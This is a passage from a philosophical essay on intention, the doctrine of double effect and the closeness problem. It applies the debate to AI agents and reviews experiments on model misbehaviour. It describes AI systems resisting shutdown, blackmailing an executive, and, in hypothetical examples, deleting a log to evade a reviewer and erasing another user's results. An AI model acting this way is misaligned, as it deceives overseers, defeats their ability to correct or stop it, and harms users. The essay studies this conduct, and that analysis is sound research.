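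The account also counts some deaths as intended even though they play no part in the agent's plan. FitzPatrick describes an area bomber who flattens a district to kill one militant. He argues that destroying an area constitutes destroying whoever is in it, so the bomber intends to kill the civilians too. By the same reasoning, Bennett's tactical bomber would intend to kill the workers inside the munitions factory but not their neighbours across the road. FitzPatrick acknowledges that the area bomber acts in spite of the civilians, whereas the terror bomber seeks them out. The counterfactual test was supposed to capture that distinction, but his notion of intention no longer does.

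Delaney proposes that when two effects are close enough, a rational agent can't intend one without intending the other. He doesn't try to define closeness. We could say that Johnston's bombers have a single intention, to detonate the weapons and kill the civilians, or that they have two intentions and can't rationally have one without the other. Delaney prefers the second description, and says that the bombers adopt the killing as an unwelcome end. This is an awkward use of "end", because nobody in the story wants the deaths for their own sake or for their effects. Delaney admits this, which is partly why he offers only two cheers in his title.

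Delaney also warns against "backsolving", which means deciding first which acts are wrong and then sorting their effects into intended and foreseen to match. This is hard to avoid when closeness is left undefined. In one of his examples, a pilot aims at civilians because his guidance system uses their movements to locate a weapons store. Delaney finds it obvious that this is wrong, and nearly as obvious that it is wrong because the pilot intends to kill them. But the pilot needs the civilians only as markers. The pilot may intend to aim at them, and we can condemn him for that, even though his plan doesn't require anyone to die.

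Chappell (2013) argues in *What have I done?* that what we intentionally do depends on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, not on any theory of closeness. Most people would say that anyone who knowingly blows a man to pieces is killing him, whatever they tell themselves. A court needs some standard like this to determine which descriptions of an act the agent has to accept responsibility for, but the standard doesn't answer Bennett's question of why the agent acted.

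### Changing the doctrine instead

Warren Quinn was willing to accept that the terror bomber may not, strictly speaking, intend any harm, and he rewrote the doctrine so that this wouldn't matter. In *direct* agency, people are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something, and their involvement is what furthers his purpose. In *indirect* agency, the agent has no such plan for them, or his plan doesn't contribute to their harm. Quinn held that harm is harder to justify when it results from direct agency.

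The terror bomber intends to involve the civilians in an explosion because that is how he hopes to win, and the cave explorers intend to involve the fat man in one. The tactical bomber's plan would work just as well if nobody lived near the factory, so his agency is indirect. We can say this without deciding whether anyone intended a death. Simon Fitzpatrick argues that a version of Quinn's distinction fits the evidence on people's moral judgements in trolley cases better than rival versions of double effect.

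Quinn's change makes it harder to explain why a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to shield others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he directly involves himself in the explosion, whereas defenders of double effect have usually wanted to say that he merely foresees his death. If we approve of his act, as most people would, we now need a reason other than the indirectness of the harm.

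Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn doesn't solve the closeness problem either. In their main example, Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary on a date, but would feel awkward with Sam sitting there. He gets rid of Sam with a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and foresees that one will kill Sam, and one does. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something, Sam's involvement served Jack's purpose, and Sam died as a result. This is direct agency by Quinn's definition, even though Sam's death was no more useful to Jack than the neighbours' deaths are to the tactical bomber.

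Quinn could answer that the harm has to come from exactly the aspect of the victim's involvement that is useful. Sam's absence from the library was useful to Jack, but the drive to the coffeehouse killed Sam, so Jack's agency would now be indirect. But the terror bomber can give the same answer. It was useful to him that the civilians seemed dead, and they were harmed by how he made them seem dead. To count the bomber's agency as direct and Jack's as indirect, Quinn has to say how closely the useful aspect must be connected with the harm, which is the question he was trying to avoid.

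A second group of examples compares cases whose differences shouldn't matter morally. David Lewis imagined a terror bomber whose enemies are convinced to give up by seeing his bombs explode above a city, an instant before the explosion kills anyone. Quinn replied that this bomber still intends to involve the people below by making bombs explode over them. Fischer and colleagues then change the case so that an optical illusion convinces the enemy. The plane creates the illusion as it begins its final approach, and from that point the release of the bombs is automatic. Nobody on the ground is involved in the illusion, so Quinn would have to call this indirect agency and treat the killing as easier to justify than in Lewis's case. It is hard to believe that the killing is easier to justify because the enemy gives up a few seconds sooner.

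FitzPatrick defends Quinn against some weaker objections but agrees that Quinn needs a notion of closeness. His example is a bomber who plans to destroy an evacuated city because enemy leaders watching from a distance will believe it is full of people. At the last minute he learns that the inhabitants have returned, and he bombs it anyway. Their presence adds nothing to his plan, so Quinn can't call this direct agency. FitzPatrick says the destruction of the city constitutes their deaths, and that the bomber therefore intends them. It seems more accurate to say that he doesn't intend their deaths but is appallingly willing to cause them, since he had already decided on the same raid when he thought nobody would die.

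Bennett mentioned a simpler way to change the doctrine, though he would have been astonished if any of its defenders had adopted it. They could accept that the terror bomber doesn't intend death and say that he intends something else that is bad enough, a lengthy disintegration of civilians' bodies. This proposal deserves more attention than Bennett gave it. Few people would think better of the bomber if they learned that he needed the bodies to stay in pieces only until the armistice. The same goes for the cave explorers. The proposal fails in Lewis's case and in Johnston's, where the bombers don't need anything to happen to anyone's body. In those cases we may have to accept that the deaths are a side effect and explain in some other way why causing them is wrong.

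None of these replies has won general agreement. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless reviewed the proposed solutions in 2015 and concluded that they fall short. Stuchlik published a response, *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect*, in 2017. In *The Closeness Problem*, a chapter of his 2021 book *Intention and Wrongdoing*, he argues that philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty and that double effect needs no criterion of closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two existing versions of the objection into a dilemma and concludes that the problem remains unsolved.

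### The deleted log

This problem can arise in an AI agent's ordinary work. Suppose an agent broke a rule while doing a task, and an automatic log recorded it. This afternoon, a reviewer will decide whether to accept the work. She will read the log if there is one, and reject the work if she finds the violation. If there is no log, she will accept the work without asking why the log is missing. The agent deletes the only copy of the log, which engineers will need next month to trace a fault. Did the agent intend to destroy the record permanently, or only to keep it from being read today?

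Let X be 1 if the agent deletes the log and 0 if it doesn't. Let A be 1 if the reviewer accepts the work and 0 otherwise. Acceptance adds 10 to the agent's utility, and deleting the log subtracts 1.

A coarse model has one variable for the fate of the log, L, which is 1 if the log is permanently lost. The equations are L = X and A = L. To apply the removal version of the test, we set L to 0. The reviewer then finds the violation whatever the agent does, so deleting the log is worth −1 and leaving it alone is worth 0. The agent no longer has a reason to delete the log, so we conclude that it intended the permanent loss.

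A fine-grained model uses two variables for whether the log can be read. T is 1 if nobody can read it today, and P is 1 if nobody can read it from tomorrow onwards. Deleting the log causes both, so T = X and P = X. The reviewer's decision depends only on whether the log can be read today, so A = T. The table gives the value of each option to the agent.

| Model and change | Delete the log | Leave it alone | What the agent does |
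|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, no change | 9 | 0 | deletes it |
| Coarse model, L set to 0 | −1 | 0 | leaves it |
| Fine model, T set to 0 | −1 | 0 | leaves it |
| Fine model, P set to 0 | 9 | 0 | deletes it |

In the fine model, the agent intended to make the log unreadable today but didn't intend to make it unreadable afterwards. The log is permanently lost only if it is unreadable both today and afterwards. If people intend a combination only when they intend each part, as Bennett assumed, then the agent didn't intend the permanent loss.

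The verdict has reversed, although the agent, the command and the consequences are the same. The guarantee version of the test has the same problem. In the coarse model, if the log were going to be lost anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 10 and the agent would leave it. In the fine model, if the log were going to become unreadable tomorrow anyway, leaving it alone would still be worth 0 and the agent would delete it. We can't choose between the models by watching what happens either, because both give the same results for each option.

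### What could justify one choice of variables?

We should split a variable when someone could change one part of it without the other and the agent's choice would depend on which part changed. In the coarse model, "the log is not permanently lost" could mean that the deletion fails and the reviewer reads the log this afternoon, or that the deletion works and a backup system restores the file tomorrow. The agent would have no reason to delete the log if it expected the deletion to fail, but it would have the same reason as before if it expected the file to be restored tomorrow. The equation A = L is wrong in the second case, where the log isn't permanently lost but the reviewer still accepts the work.

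By this standard the fine model is better, and it will often be better for software too. Delaney quotes a later suggestion of Bennett's that two effects are tightly bound together when an ordinary person would find it inconceivable to have one without the other. Turning ashes back into a building, for example, is fantasy. Delaney didn't see how to extend the idea to harder cases, but a deleted file is an easy one, because administrators often restore files from backups. A software agent may really have needed the file gone only for a while, though the same claim would sound mad from a bomber.

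FitzPatrick's account is less decisive here. He gives erasing a computer file as an example of a constitutive relation, since erasing the file is erasing the text in it. The agent therefore can't claim that it intended to erase only the log and not the record of its violation. But the log's absence next month could count as part of the erasure or as a later state of affairs, like the union's collapse, and he gives no rule for deciding which.

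How the agent itself divided up its options also matters. On Beddor and Goldstein's definition, an agent can intend only something that corresponds to one or more of the alternatives it is choosing between. William III could intend to avoid war with France without intending to avoid nuclear war, because he had no concept of nuclear weapons and so couldn't have been deciding about them. Similarly, an agent that considered only "delete the log" and "leave the log" may never have had a separate aim for today. This is close to Harman's point, and it favours the coarse model for an unreflective agent.

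But thinking about an effect can't be enough. Beddor and Goldstein describe a drinker who considers tomorrow's hangover and drinks anyway. If we listed everything she had considered among her alternatives, she would count as intending the hangover. They suggest we could leave out anything she doesn't believe will help satisfy her desires. For the deleted log, this would leave out the log's absence from tomorrow onwards, so once the agent has drawn the distinction, we are back to the fine model.

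An investigator can look for the distinction in the agent's written reasoning, or offer the agent a choice that depends on it. Suppose the agent can also block access to the log until tomorrow, with the same penalty of 1, so that blocking and deleting are both worth 9. If the agent blocks access in run after run, it wants the log out of the way only for today. If it keeps choosing deletion, the permanent loss probably serves one of its goals, or it has a habit of deleting things. The new option may give the agent an idea it didn't have before, so its choice is better evidence of what it intends now than of what it intended when it deleted the original log.

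Moral or legal purposes might justify a coarser description. Ordinary people would say the agent destroyed the log, and a company's rules may forbid destroying logs without mentioning how long anyone wanted them gone. Chappell's standard would support holding the agent, or whoever deployed it, to that description. The danger is Delaney's backsolving. An investigator who already disapproves of the agent can merge two variables to get a verdict of intentional destruction, and a sympathetic one can split them to avoid it. Investigators should choose the variables before seeing the result and use the same ones for every agent they compare.

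However finely we split the variables, the agent intended more than getting its work accepted. We can keep narrowing what it intended, since it needed only the lines about the violation to be unreadable, and only until the reviewer made up her mind. But some part of the deletion had to defeat the review by keeping her from learning about the violation, or the agent would have had no reason to delete anything.

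The exception would be an agent in the position of Johnston's bombers. Suppose the reviewer looks only at a status light, which turns green as soon as a deletion begins. The agent needs the green light but doesn't need any part of the log to be missing. The loss of the log is then a side effect on any sensible choice of variables, and we shouldn't stretch the word "intend" to cover it. We can still object that the agent misled the reviewer and destroyed a record to do it.

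In the original case, the fine model is also more useful for preventing a repeat. A backup that restores the log tomorrow would help the engineers, but the agent would still have the same reason to delete the log this afternoon. A protected copy that the reviewer reads today would make the deletion pointless.

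## Can an agent act because of a harm without intending it?

The agent that deleted the log needed slightly less than the harm it caused. Kamm argues that some agents don't intend a harm even though they wouldn't act unless all of it were going to happen. Kamm gives an example without harm, in which a person decides to go on living because she will not be in pain. She would decide otherwise if she expected pain, but she isn't living in order to avoid pain. Being free of pain is a *condition for acting*, an effect without which she wouldn't act but which she doesn't act to produce.

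The removal version of the test classifies an effect as intended if the agent wouldn't act without it, so it misclassifies every condition as intended.

### A party, a trolley and a grieving town

Liao's *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* discusses a case from Kamm's 2007 book *Intricate Ethics*. A host wants to throw a party to have fun. It will leave a big mess, and she wouldn't hold it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her friends to feel indebted and help. Suppose the fun is worth 10 to her, the preparations −1 and cleaning up alone −12. The party is worth 10 − 1 = 9 if her friends feel indebted and 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 if they don't. If we remove the feeling of debt, she cancels, so the removal version implies that she intended to make her friends feel indebted. Kamm thinks this is wrong, because the host's goal is to have fun and her friends' feeling of debt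 only keeps the cleanup from outweighing it.

Kamm uses the party to explain a harder case by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the ordinary trolley case, double effect allows a bystander to turn the trolley away from five people and towards one man, because his death does nothing to save them. In Thomson's version, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley would hit them from the other direction if the man's body didn't stop it. The bystander now seems to need the trolley to hit the man. Thomson thought turning the trolley was still permissible, since an extra bit of track could hardly make a difference, and she concluded that we should give up double effect.

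*Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (Otsuka, 2008) reports that most moral philosophers who have given an opinion share her judgement about the loop. The public is more divided. In an online test by the psychologist Marc Hauser, about 90% of participants said it was permissible to turn the trolley in the ordinary case, but participants split roughly evenly over a case modelled on the loop.

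Kamm tried to show that the bystander may turn the trolley even if we mustn't intend harm. On her account, the bystander turns it to stop it from hitting the five from the front. It could then hit them from behind, but the man on the loop will prevent that. The bystander acts *because* the trolley will hit the man, just as the host acts because her friends will feel indebted, but not *in order* to make it hit him. If the man weren't there, the bystander would have no reason to turn the trolley, so under the removal version the bystander again intends the hit, which Kamm denies.

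The doctrine of triple effect builds on this distinction. Double effect recognises intended effects and merely foreseen ones, and triple effect adds a third class, effects because of which we act. As Markoč quotes it, the doctrine holds that a greater good may justify a lesser evil that we must not intend, even if we act only on condition that the evil will occur. He also reports that Kamm no longer accepts the doctrine, but she still uses the distinction to identify intentions in her 2025 article. She argues there that a bad intention doesn't by itself make an otherwise justified act impermissible.

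That article returns to a case Kamm first discussed in 2000. In it, bombing a military facility will also kill civilians. The townspeople could quickly rebuild the facility, which would make the raid pointless, but they won't because they will be grieving. If the attackers learned that nobody would die, they would call off the raid. Kamm thinks the attackers bomb because the deaths will occur, but need not intend those deaths. The raid destroys the facility, and the deaths only help to keep it out of action.

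Her "some reason" wording of the test doesn't help here, because the attackers would have a decisive reason not to act. Bennett's third reading doesn't help either, because the grief and the failure to rebuild both result from the deaths and wouldn't happen without them.

### Would the agent do anything extra?

Kamm therefore adds another test. Suppose the raid has destroyed the facility but, to the attackers' surprise, nobody has died. If the attackers would now do something additional to kill the civilians, they intended the deaths; if not, the deaths were only a condition. Kamm specifies that the additional act must be easy, free of risk and undetectable. Otherwise the attackers might hold back because they were short of bombs or afraid of getting caught.

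The loop case has a similar test. Suppose the trolley will jump over the man and carry on towards the five unless the bystander gives it an extra push. The push isn't needed to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, so its only use is to make the trolley hit the man. Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, suggests another version, in which the trolley would drag the man along with it unless the bystander pushed harder. Kamm argues that a bystander who turned the trolley need not be willing to give the extra push, and so need not have intended the trolley to hit the man.

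The test draws on Bratman's account of what intentions do. Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, illustrates it with Ben, who will receive $3,000,000 for filling a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and reluctantly keeps pumping. His attitude to their deaths lacks three features of an intention:

1. An intention gives the agent a problem to solve. Ben has to work out how to fill the house with gas, but he doesn't have to find a way of killing the family.
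2. An intention rules out incompatible plans. Ben could consistently take an opportunity to let the family escape while he went on pumping.
3. An intention normally leads the agent to try. Ben tries to fill the house, and doesn't try to kill anyone.

Kamm argues that the bystander's attitude to the man on the loop lacks these features too. The bystander only notices that turning the trolley is enough to hit him, and doesn't look for ways to do it. The refusal to give an extra push shows that the bystander isn't trying to hit him. The bystander could also turn the trolley and then try to pull the man out of its way. If the rescue failed, the man's body would save the five, and if it succeeded, the five would be no worse off than if nobody had acted. This plan is consistent, but it makes sense only if the rescue might fail, because someone certain of rescuing the man would have no reason to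 turn the trolley.

Liao replies that people can intend a harm without looking for a way to cause it or being ready to try again. In his example, our mortal enemy is a guest at a party and asks us for a tray of nuts. We happen to notice that it contains nuts to which he is fatally allergic, and we pass it to him, as good manners require. Liao thinks that we clearly intend his death, even though we never looked for a way to kill him. He adds that this would still be true if we wouldn't try anything else after he decided not to eat the nuts.

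The wording of Kamm's 2025 test answers part of this objection. If we wouldn't try again because every other method would be difficult or would expose us as murderers, we might still nudge the tray closer when nobody was looking, and Kamm's test would show that we intended the death. But someone might be willing to kill only by doing what good manners required, and would refuse even to nudge the tray. Liao seems right that such a person intends the death when he passes the tray.

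Markoč similarly argues that some intentions depend on a particular method, as when someone intends to go for a run only if his favourite trainers are clean. He also denies that the three features are enough for an intention. A doctor treating cancer might compare several kinds of chemotherapy, all of which damage the patient's organs, without intending the damage.

An agent that takes the extra step clearly intends the harm at that point, but it may have formed that intention only after finding that its first act had failed. An agent that refuses may never have intended the harm, or may have intended to cause it, but only in one particular way.

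### What was the goal?

Kamm's account of the loop depends on treating "stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front" as a separate goal. Liao finds this implausible because a trolley coming from behind would be just as deadly and might even arrive sooner, so the bystander has the same reason to prevent either collision. The goal is more naturally described as stopping the trolley from hitting the five at all, and the man's body achieves that. The party case is different because having fun and avoiding a mess are separate concerns.

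Kamm compares the loop to a case with two vehicles. The bystander turns the trolley onto the side track, where it presses a button as it stops, sending a wagon towards the five. The wagon hits the one man and stops. The second threat looks more like a new one here than in the loop, and Kamm thinks the two cases are morally the same.

Otsuka gives the same answer to both cases. If we leave aside the collision with the one man, turning the trolley doesn't reduce the danger to the five. In the wagon case, the trolley still threatens them by setting the wagon in motion. Otsuka accepts what Kamm says about the party, since people don't do something in order to reduce its own bad consequences. But he doubts that anyone can distinguish the loop from toppling a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

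Kamm replies that turning the trolley has a purpose of its own, even if something later defeats it. She imagines a trolley that will jump over the five if the bystander speeds it up. It would then loop round and hit them from behind, but a man on the loop is in the way. Speeding up the trolley accomplishes something before it hits anyone. She also suggests that the bystander might aim only to stop the trolley from hitting the five in the way it was originally going to, with their eventual rescue a foreseen benefit, although she calls this reading unrealistic. Otsuka still held that the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man, but he conceded to Kamm that the possibility of trying to rescue the man counts against this view. He also dropped an argument based on a more complicated loop because he concluded that the bystander's intention there didn't settle the original case.

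Pruss (2022) raises a different problem in *Triple effect, looping trolley and felix culpa*. Kamm's account requires the man's presence to overcome a danger, but he is on the track the whole time, so the five are never in danger from behind. Harrison Lee, a reader of Pruss's blog, replied with another version of the party case, in which the friends feel so indebted that they never make a mess. The host relies on a feeling that prevents a problem instead of solving one, and she still isn't throwing the party to produce that feeling.

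Lee's reply seems right, but it doesn't answer Pruss and Liao's other complaint, that there is nothing especially bad about a blow from the front. Pruss keeps triple effect for a theological case, in which God lets Adam and Eve act freely, although they will sin, because great goods will follow from their sin. Pruss thinks that free will is good in itself, so letting them act freely would be worthwhile even if nothing further came of it.

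The grieving town doesn't meet that standard. Kamm says there would be no point in bombing the facility if the town could quickly rebuild it, so the attackers gain nothing from destroying it unless it stays destroyed. It seems more natural to say that their goal is to keep the facility out of action and that the deaths are part of how they achieve it. Kamm is right about the order of events when she says the deaths sustain a success and don't produce it, but that order doesn't settle whether the attackers aim only to destroy the facility or also to keep it from being rebuilt.

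Even if Kamm is right about what these agents intend, their victims may still have a complaint. Liao describes someone who invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company, but who wouldn't have invited him without expecting him to insist on paying. On Kamm's distinction, the host acts because his friend will pay and not in order to make him pay, yet Liao thinks the host is taking advantage of his friend. This remains true if the host resolves to pay the bill, says nothing about its size and at first refuses his friend's offer, because he is still counting on his friend's money even though he accepts some risk of having to pay.

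Kamm answers that, in the original party, the guests would leave the host worse off than if they had stayed at home, so their help only removes a problem they create. Liao replies that friends aim to do more than leave each other no worse off. Kamm's answer also doesn't extend to the loop, where the man on the track threatens nobody. His presence benefits the five and results in his death.

### The missing row

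Kamm's condition should have its own row in the table of agents' responses to the removal, guarantee and redundancy versions of the test. Suppose the attackers assign a value of 10 to keeping the facility out of action and −4 to the raid itself. They don't value the deaths for their own sake. The values and results below are calculated from these invented numbers, not taken from Kamm's work.

| What changes | Bomb | Don't bomb | What the attackers do |
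|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | bomb |
| Removal: the civilians are safe in deep shelters | −4 | 0 | stop |
| Guarantee: a flood will kill the same civilians that day | 6 | 0 | continue |
| Redundancy: the town has no steel for rebuilding | 6 | 0 | continue |

In the removal version, the town rebuilds and the attackers have wasted 4. In the guarantee version, the townspeople will grieve whether or not anyone bombs them, but grief doesn't damage a standing facility, so the attackers still have to destroy it. In the redundancy version, the bombs still contribute to the result but the deaths no longer do.

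An agent that treats the harm only as a condition for acting stops only under removal, unlike the three kinds of agent already in the table. A side-effect agent never stops, a means agent always stops, and a saboteur who wants the harm for its own sake stops both when it is removed and when it is guaranteed. An investigator who uses only the removal and redundancy versions will therefore mistake a condition for an end, since in both cases the agent stops under removal and continues under redundancy. The guarantee version, which seemed to add nothing, distinguishes the two because only the saboteur stops under it.

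An agent that uses the loss as a means can produce the same row. The software agent whose job needed both free memory and the removal of a frozen program also stopped only under removal. Kamm distinguishes between refusing to act unless we achieve two goals and refusing to act unless something will defeat a bad effect of achieving our one goal. That distinction may be good, but we can't detect it with these three changes.

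### The verdict from minimal sets

The definition of intention that Ward and colleagues use also treats the two agents alike. For the grieving town, the alternative is to not bomb, so a minimal set of guaranteed outcomes has to make not bombing worth at least 6. Suppose for now that the bombs kill the civilians directly.

| What will happen even without the raid | Value of not bombing | Is it at least 6? |
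|---|---|---|
| The civilians die | 0 | no |
| The facility lies in ruins | 0 | no |
| Both | 10 | yes |

If only the deaths are guaranteed, the facility keeps working. If an accident destroys the facility but nobody dies, the town rebuilds it. Not bombing is as good as bombing only when both outcomes are guaranteed. The two together therefore form a minimal set, and the definition counts both as intended. But Kamm says the attackers need not intend the deaths. Neither she nor Ward and colleagues make this comparison, which rests on the same invented numbers.

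Adding a variable for whether the facility stays out of action doesn't remove the conflict. Guaranteeing that outcome would be enough by itself, so it forms a minimal set. But the ruins and the deaths still form another, because neither is enough without the other. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to any minimal set, so the deaths still count as intended.

The party case gives a different result. Holding the party is worth 9 to the host. If she would have the same fun without it, staying at home would be worth 10, because she would avoid the preparations and the mess. Guaranteeing the fun is therefore enough by itself to make her stay at home, so her friends' feeling of debt belongs to no minimal set. This result agrees with Kamm's view.

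The two cases have different results because the threat to the goal comes from a different source in each. The mess exists only if the host throws the party, whereas the town would rebuild its facility however it was destroyed. Minimal sets therefore include an effect that deals with an obstacle the agent would have faced anyway, but leave out one that only deals with a problem the agent's own act created. Leaving it out fits Otsuka's remark that people don't do something to reduce the bad consequences of doing it.

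That line is sensible, but the definition doesn't draw it reliably. Suppose the bombs hit only the facility, and exploding munitions kill the civilians nearby. If an accident blew up the facility, the same civilians would die, the town would grieve and nobody would rebuild. Guaranteeing the facility's destruction would then be enough to make not bombing worth 10, so the deaths would drop out of the minimal set and no longer count as intended. Kamm's story is consistent with either the bombs or the munitions killing the civilians. The attackers have the same plan in both cases, and it is hard to believe that what they intend depends on which explosion kills people.

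In the loop case, whether the collision with the man counts as intended also depends on the model. If one variable stands for danger from the front, we can guarantee that this danger disappears without anyone turning the trolley. Nothing then threatens the five from behind, so the collision is unnecessary and, under the definition, not intended. But Otsuka's objection applies here too, because the guarantee gives the bystander more than turning the trolley did. It removes the danger altogether, whereas turning the trolley only exchanges one danger for another. If the model instead has a single variable for whether something stops the trolley, and only the man's body can stop it, the bystander intends the collision under the definition.

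### A program that keeps coming back

A software agent can be in the same position as the attackers. Suppose the frozen program on the shared server belongs to another user. A supervising program relaunches it whenever that user's unfinished results are in memory, and it freezes again each time. Restarting the server closes the program and erases the results. If the results survived, the supervisor would relaunch the program.

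With the same numbers as before, restarting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 2. If the server saves and reloads the results, the program returns, so restarting is worth only 2 − 1 = 1 and the agent waits. If a clean-up is going to delete the results but leave the frozen program running, the agent still needs to restart to get 9 instead of 2. The same is true if the administrators switch off the supervisor. The attackers produced this same pattern, and the loss again counts as intended under minimal sets, because waiting becomes as good as restarting only if the program closes and the results disappear.

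Kamm's further test is easy to set up here. After the agent restarts the server, an unexpected backup restores the other user's results, and the supervisor is about to relaunch the program. The agent can delete the results with a single command, which nobody will notice and which carries a penalty of only 0.1. There should be no harmless way to keep the program closed, such as switching off the supervisor, because even an agent that had been using the loss as a means might choose it.

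An agent that cares only about its job will delete the results. It has already restarted the server, so the restart no longer counts against deleting them. Deleting them is therefore worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, and leaving them alone is worth 2. Giving some weight to the other user's loss doesn't produce the agent Kamm has in mind. If the loss subtracts *h* from the agent's utility, the agent restarts the server only if 9 − *h* is at least 2, so *h* can be at most 7. It refuses to delete the results afterwards only if 9.9 − *h* is at most 2, so *h* must be at least 7.9. No value of *h* meets both conditions.

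The same problem arises with other numbers. Suppose an agent chooses by adding up the value of the results it expects. If a harm is valuable enough to justify an act with serious drawbacks, it will also justify an extra step with almost none. An agent that restarts the server but refuses to delete the results must therefore care about something besides what happens to the job and to the other user's work. It might follow a rule against any command whose only use is to destroy someone's work. That rule would allow a restart, which has another use.

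The extra step therefore distinguishes two agents that behave identically under removal, guarantee and redundancy. Kamm would say that the agent with the rule didn't intend the loss when it restarted the server. Liao's party guest example is a reason for caution, because the agent may be willing to destroy the results by restarting the server but not with a delete command. A model that had learned to refuse openly destructive commands would pass Kamm's test even if it had been counting on the loss.

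The result still helps predict what the agent will do. If the administrators start backing up everyone's results, an agent without the rule has a reason to delete the backups, because they allow the frozen program to return, while an agent with the rule will leave them alone.

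## What have researchers found by altering the scenario and watching whether an AI agent still does harm?

We knew what the software agent wanted because we had invented it. Researchers who study real language models have to infer what a model is after by altering a scenario and seeing what the model does differently. They have run many such experiments since 2025, mostly to find out whether a model was protecting itself, cheating or confused. Some of their alterations come close to a version of the counterfactual test, though the researchers weren't usually trying to separate means from side effects. How close they come depends on whether the researchers changed the harm that the act would cause, what the harm would achieve, or only the model's instructions.

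### Shutdown and the order of priorities

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) is the largest study of models that stop people from switching them off, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it learned that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. It counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

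Schlatter and colleagues then changed the instructions. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown request, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Saying that this applied even if the task went unfinished lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and saying that shutdown took priority over all other instructions lowered it to 2%. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

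None of these changes amounts to the counterfactual test, because disabling the script would have worked equally well in every condition and let the model finish its problems. Suppose a model gains 10 by staying on and loses 4 by disobeying. It disables the script, because 10 − 4 = 6 is more than the 0 it gets by complying. If a firmer instruction raises the loss to 12, disabling the script yields −2, so the model complies. The sums are the same whether the 10 comes from finishing the maths or from staying on for its own sake. The experiment therefore measures how much weight a model gives to the instruction, but doesn't show why it resisted.

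Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes in each condition. Under their stricter measure, the model complied only if it immediately issued the command that would shut it down. Gemini complied in 7% of episodes without advance warning, and in 84% when the user had warned it that a shutdown message might come and told it to comply. The figure reached 100% when the user also said that complying took precedence over everything else and meant continuing to issue the command, and it stayed there when the user added that a newer model would replace Gemini. The same instructions ended all resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

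In their most informative variation, the researchers kept the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers. All three models then complied every time. This variation does change what the harm would achieve, because staying on no longer helps with the maths. It resembles giving the software agent its finished job, a test that can't show whether a harm is a means or a side effect. That limitation hardly matters here, because a model could get more problems only if the shutdown failed, so the models had apparently resisted as a means to finishing the task.

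The DeepMind researchers concluded that it was unclear to the models which instruction took priority, and that this setting offers little evidence of a drive to survive. Some readers objected that, even without such a drive, a model that blocks its own shutdown to finish a task is already pursuing an instrumental goal, and that overriding the goal with an instruction doesn't show it was absent. The reply was that people can limit a goal that came from the prompt by changing the prompt, whereas a lasting goal of the model's own would be much harder to limit. Both sides therefore treat blocking the shutdown as a means to finishing the task, but they disagree about how worrying that is when one clear sentence in the prompt can prevent it.

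Thorstad adds that this was a single task with no significant harm at stake, and that the resistance to clear instructions came largely from one model out of thirteen. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about the catastrophes he writes about, but they don't help explain why the models resisted. The DeepMind control also can't rule out a slight preference for staying on. Once the answers were in, nothing competed with the request to shut down, so even a weak tendency to follow requests would have been enough to make the models comply.

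### Taking away the reason for blackmail

In the 2025 experiments for *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic had 16 models each play an agent that monitored email at a fictional company. The agent learned that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It had two possible reasons to blackmail him: the threat of replacement, and a conflict between its assigned goal of serving American interests and the company's new direction. Anthropic removed one or both and ran each model 100 times per condition. The table gives the blackmail rates for five of the models.

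| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |

In the last condition, the emails made clear that nobody was going to replace the agent, and it had no assigned goal that the company could obstruct. The agent had nothing to gain from blackmail, so this is again like handing over the finished job. The result shows that the models weren't blackmailing for its own sake, or out of a habit of exploiting any secret they found. Blackmail works by putting pressure on someone, so the pressure on Kyle was a means.

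Exposing Kyle's affair is a different harm. A blackmailer needs the victim to fear exposure and has to carry out the threat only if the victim doesn't comply. In one run, however, Claude Sonnet 3.6 used the exposure itself as a means. It skipped the threat and wrote to Kyle's wife because it reasoned that a personal crisis would keep him too busy to wipe the system.

The "threat only" column helps show which reason mattered to which model. GPT-4.1 stopped without the goal conflict, so it had probably been acting for its assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 mostly continued, but like Alice with her donation, it may still have been acting partly for the reason that was removed. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic removed the assigned goal along with the conflict. Anthropic also told the agent that its replacement had the same priorities, and some models wrote that they couldn't verify this.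 Others wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

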